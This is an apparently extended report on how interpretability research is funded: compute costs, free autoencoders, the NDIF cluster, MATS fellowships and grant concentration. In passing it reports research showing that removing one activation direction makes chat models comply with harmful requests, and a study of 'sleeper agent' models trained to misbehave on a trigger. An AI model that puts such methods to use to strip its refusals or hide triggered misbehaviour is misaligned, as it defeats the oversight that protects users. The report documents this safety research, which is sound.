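Interpretability researchers spend part of their grants on computing. They also need models whose internals they can inspect, which they can't always buy, because companies such as Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models. Free models, software and trained autoencoders partly compensate for this, and they make some kinds of research much cheaper than others.

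### What a project uses

To study a model with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers run it on a large collection of text or images, store its activations, train the SAEs, and work out what the features mean. Training can take nearly all of the processor time. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of the image generator Stable Diffusion, generating 52,500 images and extracting the activations took about 11 GPU-hours, while training all the SAEs took about 672. A GPU-hour is one hour of computing on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

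The storage required depends on how much of the model the researchers want to examine. Stable Diffusion builds an image in 50 steps, but the researchers needed activations from only six. Those filled about 48 gibibytes, while activations from all 50 would have filled about 409. Language models can require far more. If a layer produces 2,000 activations for each token (a word or part of a word) and each takes up two bytes, storing that layer's activations for a billion tokens requires 4 terabytes.

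Probes need much less computing power than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A researcher can often store activations for a few thousand examples and train the probe on an ordinary computer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) notes that a comprehensive set of SAEs still requires a lot of computing power compared with probing or steering.

SAE researchers also have to label the features they find, and they increasingly pay for language models to do this. One model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. A second model uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the description is scored on the accuracy of those predictions. Chanin (2026) reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, does this by default for 1,000 randomly chosen features, with a total budget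 of 2 million tokens.

### The price of a published study

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes its computing in unusual detail. Transcoders resemble SAEs, but they imitate a calculation inside the model instead of reconstructing its activations. The published experiments took between 1,000 and 1,200 hours on H200s, a type of Nvidia GPU. An H200 cost $6.88 an hour to rent on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price the experiments would cost between $6,900 and $8,300.

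That is roughly one or two months' income for someone living on a Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) stipend, and less than 1% of the budget of a $1 million project. The total leaves out exploratory runs whose results did not appear in the paper. If including them tripled the total, it would be $21,000 to $25,000, which is most of an average LTFF grant but about 2% of the $1 million project.

Other studies cost much less. The experiments in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) would take about 180 hours on H100s, an older GPU that rents for $2.95 an hour. That study used crosscoders, a type of autoencoder, trained on two versions of a model at once to find what chat training had changed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of training cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers.

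| Work | Processor time | Rental cost | Share of average LTFF grant in 2022–23 ($34,600) | Share of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder study of small models | 180 H100-hours | $530 | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| One cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B (estimate) | 210 H100-hours | $620 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| Published experiments in the transcoder study | 1,000–1,200 H200-hours | $6,900–$8,300 | 20–24% | 0.7–0.8% |
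| One cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B (estimate) | 3,844 H100-hours | $11,300 | 33% | 1.1% |

Gemma is a family of free models from Google, and the "2B" and "9B" versions have about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The larger transcoder takes 18 times as much computing power to train as the smaller one, partly because it has more features and trains on more text. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) used the same amount of training text for both models, and the computing time rose less steeply. Training 30 SAEs on two GPUs took 17 hours for the 2B model and 60 hours for the 9B model.

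Ameisen and colleagues assumed that the GPUs would run at half their theoretical speed. A small group with less efficient software would pay more, and it might also face a higher hourly price. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different data, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much more a newcomer would pay per hour.

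### Credits, machines and software

In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered to pay for cloud computing and access to commercial models. It aimed to decide on most applications within about two months but expected to handle some requests for research expenses faster. A $50,000 grant, the bottom of its typical range, would cover the cost of the published transcoder experiments at least six times over.

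Credits for commercial models are of limited use to interpretability researchers because they pay only for a model's outputs, and companies do not normally let customers record the model's activations. Researchers can use the credits to label features, write test data or run a black-box judge. They can also run black-box baselines on a leading commercial model to compare with a white-box method, but the credits do not let them apply the white-box method to that model.

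Schmidt Sciences asked applicants to its 2026 call to choose between money for computing and time on its own machines, which include GPUs, large-scale storage and fast networking. It also offered credits for commercial models and help from professional software engineers. The rental price of an H200 GPU rose 14.7% in the last full week of November, so a group that takes money for a three-year project could end up buying much less computing than planned. A group that uses Schmidt Sciences' machines avoids this risk but must fit its experiments to the available hardware.

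Schmidt Sciences can share its machines among many grantees, whereas the cluster the Longtermism Fund helped pay for at Harvard was for a single research group.

Grants for software can reach many more people for less money. Neel Nanda regranted about $20,000, enough to pay for about 7,000 H100-hours, to TransformerLens, SAELens and their developers. The money helped maintain these libraries, which other researchers use for free. Google also relies on SAELens, and its *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page shows users how to load Google's autoencoders with a few lines of the library's code. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, advised the team that trained those autoencoders, so he helped supply both the autoencoders and the software for using them.

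### A public cluster

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the state-funded service at Northeastern University, helps researchers study models that are hard to run on a small grant. The largest language model listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama-3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone occupy 810 gigabytes, and an H100 GPU normally has 80 gigabytes of memory. A researcher would probably have to rent two servers with eight GPUs each, at about $47 an hour in total. Leaving them on for a month would cost $34,000, nearly as much as an average LTFF grant.

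NDIF hosts the model, so researchers do not each need a copy. The service also offers smaller language models and an image generator. It runs on publicly funded machines at the University of Illinois, including a cluster described in NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

It is harder to establish how many people use NDIF. It is building its user community with a network of 63 universities and colleges, but these are potential users and may not all run experiments. Philanthropic funders also benefit from the service. Schmidt Sciences, for example, could fund the lie-detection contest without building something similar from scratch.

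### Free autoencoders from Google

Google has released two large collections of trained autoencoders. For the first, Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing power as it had used to train Gemma 2 9B and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. It hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research.

Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind (2025) knew of no larger open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. The collection covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes transcoders for every layer and SAEs for three places in each. It has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, probably because transcoders that span many layers are much more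 expensive to train.

Google's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page does not track downloads, so download figures can't be used to measure the demand. Published research gives some indication of it. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme built Circuit Tracer, a library for drawing graphs of how features affect one another and the model's output. Its first version used transcoders from Gemma Scope, according to Neuronpedia, a website where researchers can browse features and circuits.

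Others have tried to make the training cheaper. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists free cross-layer transcoders for two small models and a library from EleutherAI for training new ones with few GPUs. A group using this method on a larger model may still have costs similar to the $11,300 in the table.

### Which studies become easier

Small models are attractive because researchers can run them many times with limited computing power. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested eight models, none with more than about 8 billion parameters, by removing features from an SAE one at a time and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. Every removal means running the model again, so the computation needed grows with the number of features and the size of the model.

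Researchers with a limited budget can still do some work on larger models. The same researchers evaluated a 70-billion-parameter model on two rented H200s, which would now cost about $14 an hour. At that price they could answer a few well-chosen questions about the model, but testing every feature would have cost much more.

Computing power also affects how far researchers can trust their results. Chanin trained four similar SAE variants, each from three random starting points. On several SAEBench scores, a different variant did best from each starting point. A group with only enough computing power for one run of each variant might therefore report an improvement that was mostly luck. Chanin also reduced one set of tests from 1,000 features to 200 "for compute reasons".

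Outside researchers can't examine a private model's internals without the company's permission, however much computing power they rent. Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose weights Anthropic had not published. Other Anthropic teams had trained the model and supported the computing cluster. When Anthropic announced free circuit-tracing tools for outside researchers, its examples came from Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. An outside group can use the tools to study multi-step reasoning in a small model, but not to check whether Claude reasons the same way. A funder could try to negotiate access for its grantees, or a researcher could take a job at the company. Otherwise, only the company can investigate its model's internals.

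Free sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also influence which method a group chooses. Suppose a group has $10,000 for computing and wants to know why certain prompts get a model to ignore its safety training. With Gemma Scope 2, it can study a model with 27 billion parameters and spend nothing on training SAEs. By Anthropic's estimate, it couldn't afford to train a cross-layer transcoder even for Gemma 2 9B. To try a new way of finding features, it would have to pay for the training and probably write the software as well. The group might therefore choose SAEs even if it thought another method was more promising.

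Google's Gemma Scope releases seem to have subsidized SAE research, which worked against Open Philanthropy's 2025 preference for alternatives. Open Philanthropy would have had to pay the full cost of a new method, while a competing SAE project started with much of its work already done. Probes were already cheap before the releases, which probably narrowed their cost advantage over SAEs.

There is direct evidence that free tools influence which model researchers choose. Chanin used an SAE from Gemma Scope for the main test of how much scores vary between repeated runs, and Gemma-2-2b for the other tests on a real language model. SAEBench's RAVEL test checks whether researchers can change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others. The developers wrote its data for Gemma-2-2b, so Chanin had to omit RAVEL when testing SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama. A researcher who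 wants a full set of scores therefore has a practical reason to choose Gemma-2-2b.

The evidence for an effect on methods is weaker. Some researchers would have trained SAEs anyway. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* uses 90 SAEs trained for the study, although Gemma Scope already existed. Free autoencoders also help critics of the method. Chanin used them in an audit and concluded that researchers should stop using two of SAEBench's measures.

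McDougall and colleagues encouraged such criticism. They published a list of research problems alongside Gemma Scope 2, including comparisons between SAEs and simple baselines, and wrote that they were less excited about fundamental research into new SAE designs. Much of the list resembles what Open Philanthropy had asked for earlier that year. If outside researchers now do more of this work, they may be responding to Open Philanthropy's money, to Google's free autoencoders or to the disappointing results that had influenced both organizations.

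## Fellowships, careers and who enters the field

Philanthropic funders pay to train new researchers, mostly through fellowships. The best documented is MATS, which pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors in Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks. Interpretability is one of several subjects they can work on. The first full-scale programme had 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*). Four years later, there were places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*).

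### Who pays for MATS

MATS depends heavily on one funder. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, of which $20.0 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave $289,000. For 2024, their listed share was 65% of $6.2 million, but the true share was probably higher because another $1.5 million came through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which used to handle MATS's finances. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* records that Open Philanthropy had given that organization $2.6 million for MATS a few months earlier.

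MATS's list does not include a reported grant of about $24 million from May 2025. Good Ventures paid $4.6 million in two payments that month, and Coefficient Giving paid another $15.5 million in July and September. These payments could be instalments of a larger commitment, but the $24 million figure remains unconfirmed.

Open Philanthropy recommended $660,000 for the research projects of MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort, and MATS recorded the payment on 30 December 2024. Another $2,321,550 followed in March 2025, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*. MATS's list omits this second sum, probably because it went to AI Safety Support, a separate nonprofit that paid fellows' stipends. The list alone therefore understates how much of the fellowship's funding came from Open Philanthropy.

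Earlier grants covered both this cohort and the one before it. MATS received $3,382,029, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, and AI Safety Support received $2,381,609, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. Altogether, Open Philanthropy provided about $8.7 million for the two cohorts' roughly 170 fellows, or about $51,000 per fellow. That is more than the average Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grant, but it also paid for offices, housing and staff.

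By autumn 2026, MATS was offering a monthly stipend of $5,000 and a monthly computing budget of $8,000. Over ten weeks, the computing budget comes to about $18,000, which is more than enough to train the larger of the cross-layer transcoders for which Anthropic estimated costs.

### How MATS chooses mentors and fellows

MATS picks its mentors before its fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have room for only 80. Twelve advisers from AI companies' safety teams, research nonprofits, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and took some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. The mentors then chose fellows, who often chose their own projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust".

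Funders have some influence over MATS because grantmakers were among its advisers and the number of places depends on how much money it can raise. In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS wrote that the amount depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about the mentors. A mentor whom Coefficient Giving's staff admire may therefore bring in money that an equally good but less familiar mentor would not.

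MATS at first kept its advisers' names private so that they could be candid about colleagues. One commenter replied that outsiders could not judge the process from statistics about the advisers' backgrounds alone, and suggested letting advisers choose to be named. MATS later published some of the names.

Fellowship places have become much harder to get. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. Language models graded their materials and helped cut the number to about 600, mentors ranked the applicants to their own groups, and about 120 people received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026).

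Interpretability mentors were especially selective. Of the 604 people who applied to their groups, 41 (6.8%) were ranked by at least one mentor, compared with 9.4% for AI control and oversight. Mathematical skill was the strongest predictor of being ranked for interpretability, whereas software engineering and soft skills counted for more in control and oversight, according to *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*. These figures exclude Neel Nanda, who runs a separate selection process.

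Connections also helped applicants get selected. References from AI safety organizations were more strongly associated with selection than any other type of reference, but they only modestly predicted how mentors later rated fellows. In three earlier cohorts, all the measures taken from applications combined explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Some applicants without such a reference probably lost places to people who were no better at research.

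### How many places go to interpretability

MATS has measured interpretability's share in different ways, so the figures below show only a rough trend.

| Cohort | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects involving mechanistic interpretability | About 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research on interpretability of any kind | 44% |
| Summer 2024 | The same, as planned before the programme | 35% |
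| Summer 2026 | Interpretability groups among those doing empirical research, excluding Nanda's | 8 of 34, or 24% |

The first two cohorts can be compared most closely on mechanistic interpretability alone. It featured in about a fifth of final projects in summer 2023, according to MATS, and in 37% of fellows' talks the following winter.

MATS decided that it had too much mechanistic interpretability, and planned to take fewer mentors from that area and more who worked on evaluations, oversight and control. Its staff had noticed that a programme with about 60 fellows could unintentionally steer a field they put at around 500 technical safety researchers. MATS planned this change even though interpretability was still the most popular subject among potential mentors and applicants. For winter 2024–25, it accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors,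 although those it accepted got a somewhat larger share of the fellows.

The LTFF had also raised its bar for funding mechanistic interpretability by early 2024. MATS and the LTFF may have influenced each other, or each may have responded independently to the same crowded field. MATS attributed its decision to the mix of research in its own cohort and did not mention pressure from a funder.

Sometimes a shortage of mentors, rather than money, limited the alternatives to interpretability. One commenter on the review, who worked in AI policy, wanted many more governance mentors. MATS replied that it had approached 25 governance researchers for the next two programmes, but that too few were willing to mentor. Funding was sufficient for the coming summer. A funder that wanted MATS to teach less interpretability would have had to help find mentors in other subjects as well as pay for them.

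### One popular mentor

Nanda mentored ten of the 63 MATS fellows in winter 2023–24. If 44% of the cohort worked on interpretability, he mentored more than a third of that group. By 2026 he had worked with about 60 MATS fellows. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the whole field of mechanistic interpretability was a couple of hundred people. His former fellows would make up a sizable part of the field even if many had left.

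Nanda also teaches people he does not take on. Applicants that winter spent about ten hours on a small open problem, and Nanda admitted 30 of them to a five-week training phase. Another 14 took part knowing they could not continue. He lectured on core techniques and sparse autoencoders, and the trainees read four papers together, three of them by Anthropic researchers. They then worked in pairs on a two-week research sprint, which Nanda used to pick his ten. More than 40 people learned roughly the same approach from the same papers, though one of the discussions was about whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all.

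One of that winter's projects became *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models and found, in each, one direction that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The paper is a good example of the style Nanda's fellows learn, in which a small team intervenes on freely available models, using little compute, and gets a clear result within a few months.

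Nanda has since changed his mind about what the field can achieve. He told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers would understand a model deeply and reliably, was probably dead. He thought sparse autoencoders were useful but overhyped, and his team had found that simple probes detected harmful prompts better. His 2026 fellows could study a model's internals or use black-box methods such as reading and editing its written reasoning, depending on the problem. A funder that supported Nanda's fellows throughout would have ended up paying for quite different research without changing its own priorities.

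Arthur Conmy, another interpretability mentor, interviews some of the people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda cannot take. This gives them a second chance, but with a mentor whose outlook is similar to Nanda's. Conmy's fellows test interpretability techniques on safety problems and compare the techniques with baselines.

### Other fellowships and courses

Redwood Research ran a more uniform programme, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), in the winter of 2022–23. It was designed to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley to explain the behaviour of small language models and test their explanations with causal scrubbing, Redwood's own method. In causal scrubbing, a researcher states which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what they compute, then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the difference doesn't matter. If the explanation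 is right, the behaviour should stay intact. REMIX gave its organizers more direct control over what people learned than MATS does, because MATS leaves methods to its mentors. Redwood later concentrated on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are trying to.

PIBBSS, the fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, also pays for some interpretability work. Its 2024 fellows were more senior than earlier fellows, and one mentor rated a paper from the fellowship at about the 70th percentile for mechanistic interpretability. Companies fund similar positions. Mace AI is paying for a doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and related subjects, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026).

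Courses cost far less per person than fellowships. Open Philanthropy gave Sincxpress Education $30,000, less than the cost of one MATS fellow, to create an online course on mechanistic interpretability for Udemy, along with free YouTube videos. It had invited applications for courses on subjects relevant to its grantmaking, according to Good Ventures' *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*. Open Philanthropy also recommended $223,569 for ARENA, the course Joseph Bloom took before getting an LTFF grant.

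Teaching of this kind may have made the field more popular than some of its leaders would like. Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. He attributed this partly to the romance of understanding an alien mind, but also to how easy it was to start and to good teaching materials, including ARENA's tutorials and his own guides. Newer areas of safety research had nothing as good. By this account, a grant for a tutorial can affect what newcomers work on for years, even if the funder only meant to help people already interested.

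### What fellows do afterwards

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. About one in 70 worked on making AI more capable. About two-thirds had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. More than half of the alumni did not reply, and those who had left the field were probably less likely to reply.

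In the survey, 78% of respondents also thought a publication of theirs possibly or probably would not have appeared without MATS. Better evidence comes from winter 2023–24, when fellows were asked at the start what they would be doing without the program, before their results could influence their answers. Only eight expected to be doing alignment research with a mentor. Many others mentioned technical jobs outside safety, coursework or independent research. MATS probably brought some people into the field or sped up their entry. It could find out how many by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

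*C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a 2025 survey in which 32 alumni said the fellowship had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that they had got a reference from their mentor. The last three benefits are mainly useful for getting the next job or grant.

Many fellows went straight on to another philanthropic grant. In winter 2023–24, 42 of them applied to the LTFF for money to continue their projects, and 30 (71%) got it, compared with 19% of all the fund's applicants over roughly the same period. A higher rate is unsurprising because fellows had already passed a demanding selection, but MATS had also designed their research-plan assignment around the LTFF's application form. An unintended effect was that new researchers learned to plan projects partly by answering the fund's questions. At the start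 of the program, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about applying for a grant, and by the end 82% felt confident.

Other fellows wanted to work for AI companies. When MATS asked the cohort which employers should attend its careers fair, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The commenter who wanted more governance mentors asked whether a training programme was best used to prepare staff for companies that could easily recruit talent themselves. Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a Google DeepMind employee, replied that some alignment research needs direct access to frontier models and that company teams are good places to learn. When a fellow joins a company, a philanthropic funder has paid for the training, but the company chooses what the researcher works on.

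A few MATS alumni have founded organizations. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", a quotation that MATS used to advertise its 2026 programme. Apollo later received SFF money and compiled the review for Schmidt Sciences. Another former fellow, Jesse Hoogland, runs Timaeus and had returned to MATS as a mentor by winter 2023–24. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs mentored the same cohort. The grants that established these organizations therefore also supplied MATS with mentors for its next group of fellows.

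### From grantee to company or funder

Open Philanthropy funded Sam Marks's postdoctoral position in David Bau's laboratory. Marks later moved to Anthropic and ran the exercise in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. Monte MacDiarmid, who had received grants from Open Philanthropy and the LTFF, also joined Anthropic and led a 2024 study there on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. In the study, simple probes detected when these models were about to misbehave.

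Both researchers' later work clearly builds on interests they had while funded. But they might have joined Anthropic even without the funding, and Anthropic, which was hiring interpretability researchers, could have trained them itself. Bloom, whom an LTFF manager had encouraged to look for a job inside an organization, took a different path. Bloom also went through MATS and, according to MATS, now leads the model transparency team at the British government's AI Security Institute.

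In winter 2023–24, fellows invited Jake Mendel to give a seminar at MATS. Mendel, who had been a research scientist at Apollo, an organization founded by a MATS alumnus, later became a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, MATS's main funder. Mendel now mentors MATS fellows who want to become grantmakers. The fellows help lead investigations into Coefficient Giving's possible grants and have about as much freedom as a new employee, according to MATS.

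The grants to MATS in 2024 and early 2025 came from Open Philanthropy's programme for building the field's capacity, not from the technical safety team that Mendel belongs to, so this is less of a conflict than it sounds. Still, the connections show how small the community is. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two directors, is also a regrantor at Manifund, and MATS says it could not have run its winter 2023–24 programme without money from another Manifund regrantor, Tristan Hume.

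### Expert grantmakers and their own circle

Funders have good reasons to hire from the field. Interpretability papers are hard for outsiders to judge, as the LTFF's Linchuan Zhang found when a researcher disputed his ranking of the work on sparse autoencoders. An expert can tell whether a probe has learned only the wording of its examples, and may notice a promising applicant who has no famous referee. Experts can also be critical of their own field. Both programme officers on Open Philanthropy's technical team had done interpretability research, yet the 2025 call required black-box baselines.

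A grantmaker who knows some applicants as former colleagues, students or friends, and the rest only from a form, can favour insiders without being dishonest. They will understand a vague proposal from someone they know because they have already discussed it, but may not understand an equally vague one from a stranger.

Funders' safeguards mostly address specific relationships. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director. Coefficient Giving addresses financial interests by donating its AI shares. MATS has a written conflict-of-interest policy and took advisers' conflicts into account when it averaged their ratings of mentors. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution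 about MATS, the podcast's host also disclosed that he had supported MATS both as an SFF evaluator and as a donor, and that MATS was sponsoring the show.

Such rules work best for ties that are easy to name, such as a shared employer or a financial stake, and do not cover a shared idea of what good research looks like. An adviser who learned interpretability from the same four papers as an applicant has nothing to declare, yet may rate the applicant more highly than a linguist would. MATS addresses this more directly than disclosure does by accepting some lower-rated mentors for variety, partly to offset its advisers' biases. Outsiders cannot easily check the effect because MATS keeps the individual ratings private.

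### Two interpretability communities

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were studying the internals of language models before most AI safety funders took an interest. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argued that "mechanistic interpretability" refers to a community as well as a method. They distinguished two technical and two cultural uses of "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it makes a causal claim about how a model works, while the broader technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to the cultural movement that grew up around AI safety, or to interpretability research as a whole. Saphra and Wiegreffe traced the confusion to a divide between this movement and the older NLP community, which eventually began to use the word for its own work.

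Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of forum posts, that safety-motivated interpretability researchers were too isolated from the rest of machine learning and had repeatedly reinvented or renamed existing ideas. One example was superposition, which Casper connected to an older literature on disentanglement, the attempt to get a network to represent different properties separately.

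Superposition and disentanglement overlap, but superposition is a hypothesis about how networks store features, while disentanglement is mainly a goal for training. A new name can be justified if it marks a new claim. Failing to read the older work is harder to excuse, since researchers may repeat its mistakes. The isolation was also only partial. Casper became a MATS mentor within a year of the complaint. Nanda has praised an academic paper from Bau's group on editing facts in language models as one of the first really good studies of its kind, though he has also used it to show how easily researchers can misread their results.

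Open Philanthropy's larger grants do not seem to have gone only to a closed circle. Most of the recipients it named under the 2021 call were professors. One of them, Yonatan Belinkov, came from the language-processing community that Saphra and Wiegreffe described, as did Christopher Potts, who led the later Stanford project. The grants to Bau after the first call, to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, to Atticus Geiger's group and to Potts total about $4.2 million. Established academics could evidently get this money, but the list of recipients does not show how many others applied and failed, or never considered applying.

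Casper's criticism fits the fellowships and small grants better. References from AI safety organizations help applicants get into MATS, many fellows then continue with LTFF funding, and mentors' references help them find jobs. An academic outside this network might not hear about a fellowship or know whom to ask for a reference. This is partly deliberate because these programmes exist to bring people into AI safety and want fellows who care about it. MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate knew as much about AI safety as someone who had completed an introductory course, but it encouraged others to apply too.

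The term "mechanistic interpretability" is a poor guide to which community a grant supported. Open Philanthropy used it for the grant that funded Marks's position, but not for its two larger grants to the same laboratory.

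## Measuring how concentrated the funding is

The more concentrated interpretability funding is, the fewer real alternatives researchers have when one funder rejects them. The main funders do not publish totals for interpretability, so measuring concentration requires adding up individual grants.

### Building the index

Good Ventures' *Grants Database* is a good place to start. It lists the recipients, topics, dates and amounts of 2,289 grants in a downloadable spreadsheet. But it has no interpretability category, and filtering for AI risk misses relevant grants. For example, Open Philanthropy filed a grant for MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort under risks from advanced AI, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*. It filed two later MATS grants under capacity building.

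The next step is to decide which grants count as interpretability. Searching for the word "interpretability" would find the fellowship grants, because their descriptions list it among the fellowship's subjects. It would miss the funding for Timaeus, because Open Philanthropy described that work in terms of singular learning theory and how models generalize. Automated databases can make worse mistakes. One files malaria charities under interpretability, so somebody has to read the grant descriptions.

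If an organization that receives a general support grant spends a fifth of its effort on interpretability, it makes sense to count a fifth of the grant, but the fraction is often a guess. Adding regrants to the original grants counts the same dollars twice, as when Open Philanthropy gives money to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which then gives it to a researcher. The simplest solution is to count only the grant to the researcher.

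The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares:

*H* = Σ *s*ᵢ²

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of the money that funder or recipient *i* accounts for. *H* is 1 if one recipient has all the money and 1/*n* if *n* recipients have equal shares, so 1/*H* is the number of equal recipients that would produce the same index. Funders and recipients need separate calculations. If a single funder divided its money equally among 100 laboratories, the index would be 1 for funders and 0.01 for recipients.

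### Eight grants and six recipients

The table below applies the formula to eight Open Philanthropy grants. It combines the three grants to Northeastern University for work in David Bau's laboratory ($562,128, $72,062 and $1,095,017).

| Recipient | Amount | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University | $1,729,207 | 60.8% | 0.3691 |
| Atticus Geiger's group | $737,000 | 25.9% | 0.0671 |
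| Leap Labs | $230,000 | 8.1% | 0.0065 |
| Neel Nanda | $70,000 | 2.5% | 0.0006 |
| FAR AI | $50,000 | 1.8% | 0.0003 |
| Sincxpress Education | $30,000 | 1.1% | 0.0001 |
| Total | $2,846,207 | 100% | *H* ≈ 0.44 |

Six recipients with equal shares would have given an index (*H*) of 0.17. The actual index is what two or three such recipients would give. Records of the postdoctoral grant differ, but using $116,072 instead of $72,062 raises *H* only to 0.45.

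The reported $24 million grant to MATS would make more difference, if confirmed. If 20% of it was for interpretability, about the share of fellows' final projects that involved mechanistic interpretability in summer 2023, MATS would have 63% of the money and *H* would be 0.46. Counting the whole grant would raise *H* to 0.80. The 20% version hardly changes *H*, even though a training programme replaces a university laboratory as the main recipient, so two very different funding patterns can have nearly the same *H*.

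The list is also incomplete. It omits Open Philanthropy's $1,000,000 for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, $743,500 for Christopher Potts at Stanford and a $100,000 follow-up grant to FAR AI. Timaeus, with $1,557,000, is a borderline case. MATS also has about $8.7 million in confirmed grants for two cohorts, including money that went to AI Safety Support for fellows' stipends. If 35% of that was for interpretability, which is the share MATS planned for summer 2024, the grants add about $3.1 million.

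| Grants included | Largest recipient | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| The original eight | Northeastern, 61% | 0.44 |
| The eight, plus 20% of the unconfirmed MATS grant | MATS, 63% | 0.46 |
| The eight, plus all of the unconfirmed MATS grant | MATS, 89% | 0.80 |
| The eight, plus Harvard, Stanford and the FAR AI follow-up | Northeastern, 37% | 0.23 |
| The same, plus Timaeus | Northeastern, 28% | 0.19 |
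| The same, plus 35% of the confirmed MATS grants | MATS, 33% | 0.20 |

The last figure depends on treating MATS and AI Safety Support as one recipient. The same Good Ventures page lists MATS Research as the organization in its heading and AI Safety Support in its description. Counting them separately would reduce *H* from 0.20 to 0.14.

The largest gap in the data is the 2021 call for proposals, because Open Philanthropy did not publish the size of each award. Bau won one of those awards, so the full data might show more or less concentration.

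### How much comes from each funder

A similar calculation for funders is even rougher. The amounts below come from publicly listed grants since 2022 that are clearly for interpretability, with grants to Timaeus counted in full. They leave out MATS and the 2021 call.

| Funder | Identified grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $6.25 million | 69% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.47 million | 16% |
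| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants | $1.14 million | 13% |
| Longtermism Fund | $0.11 million | 1% |
| Manifund regrantors | $0.02 million | Under 1% |

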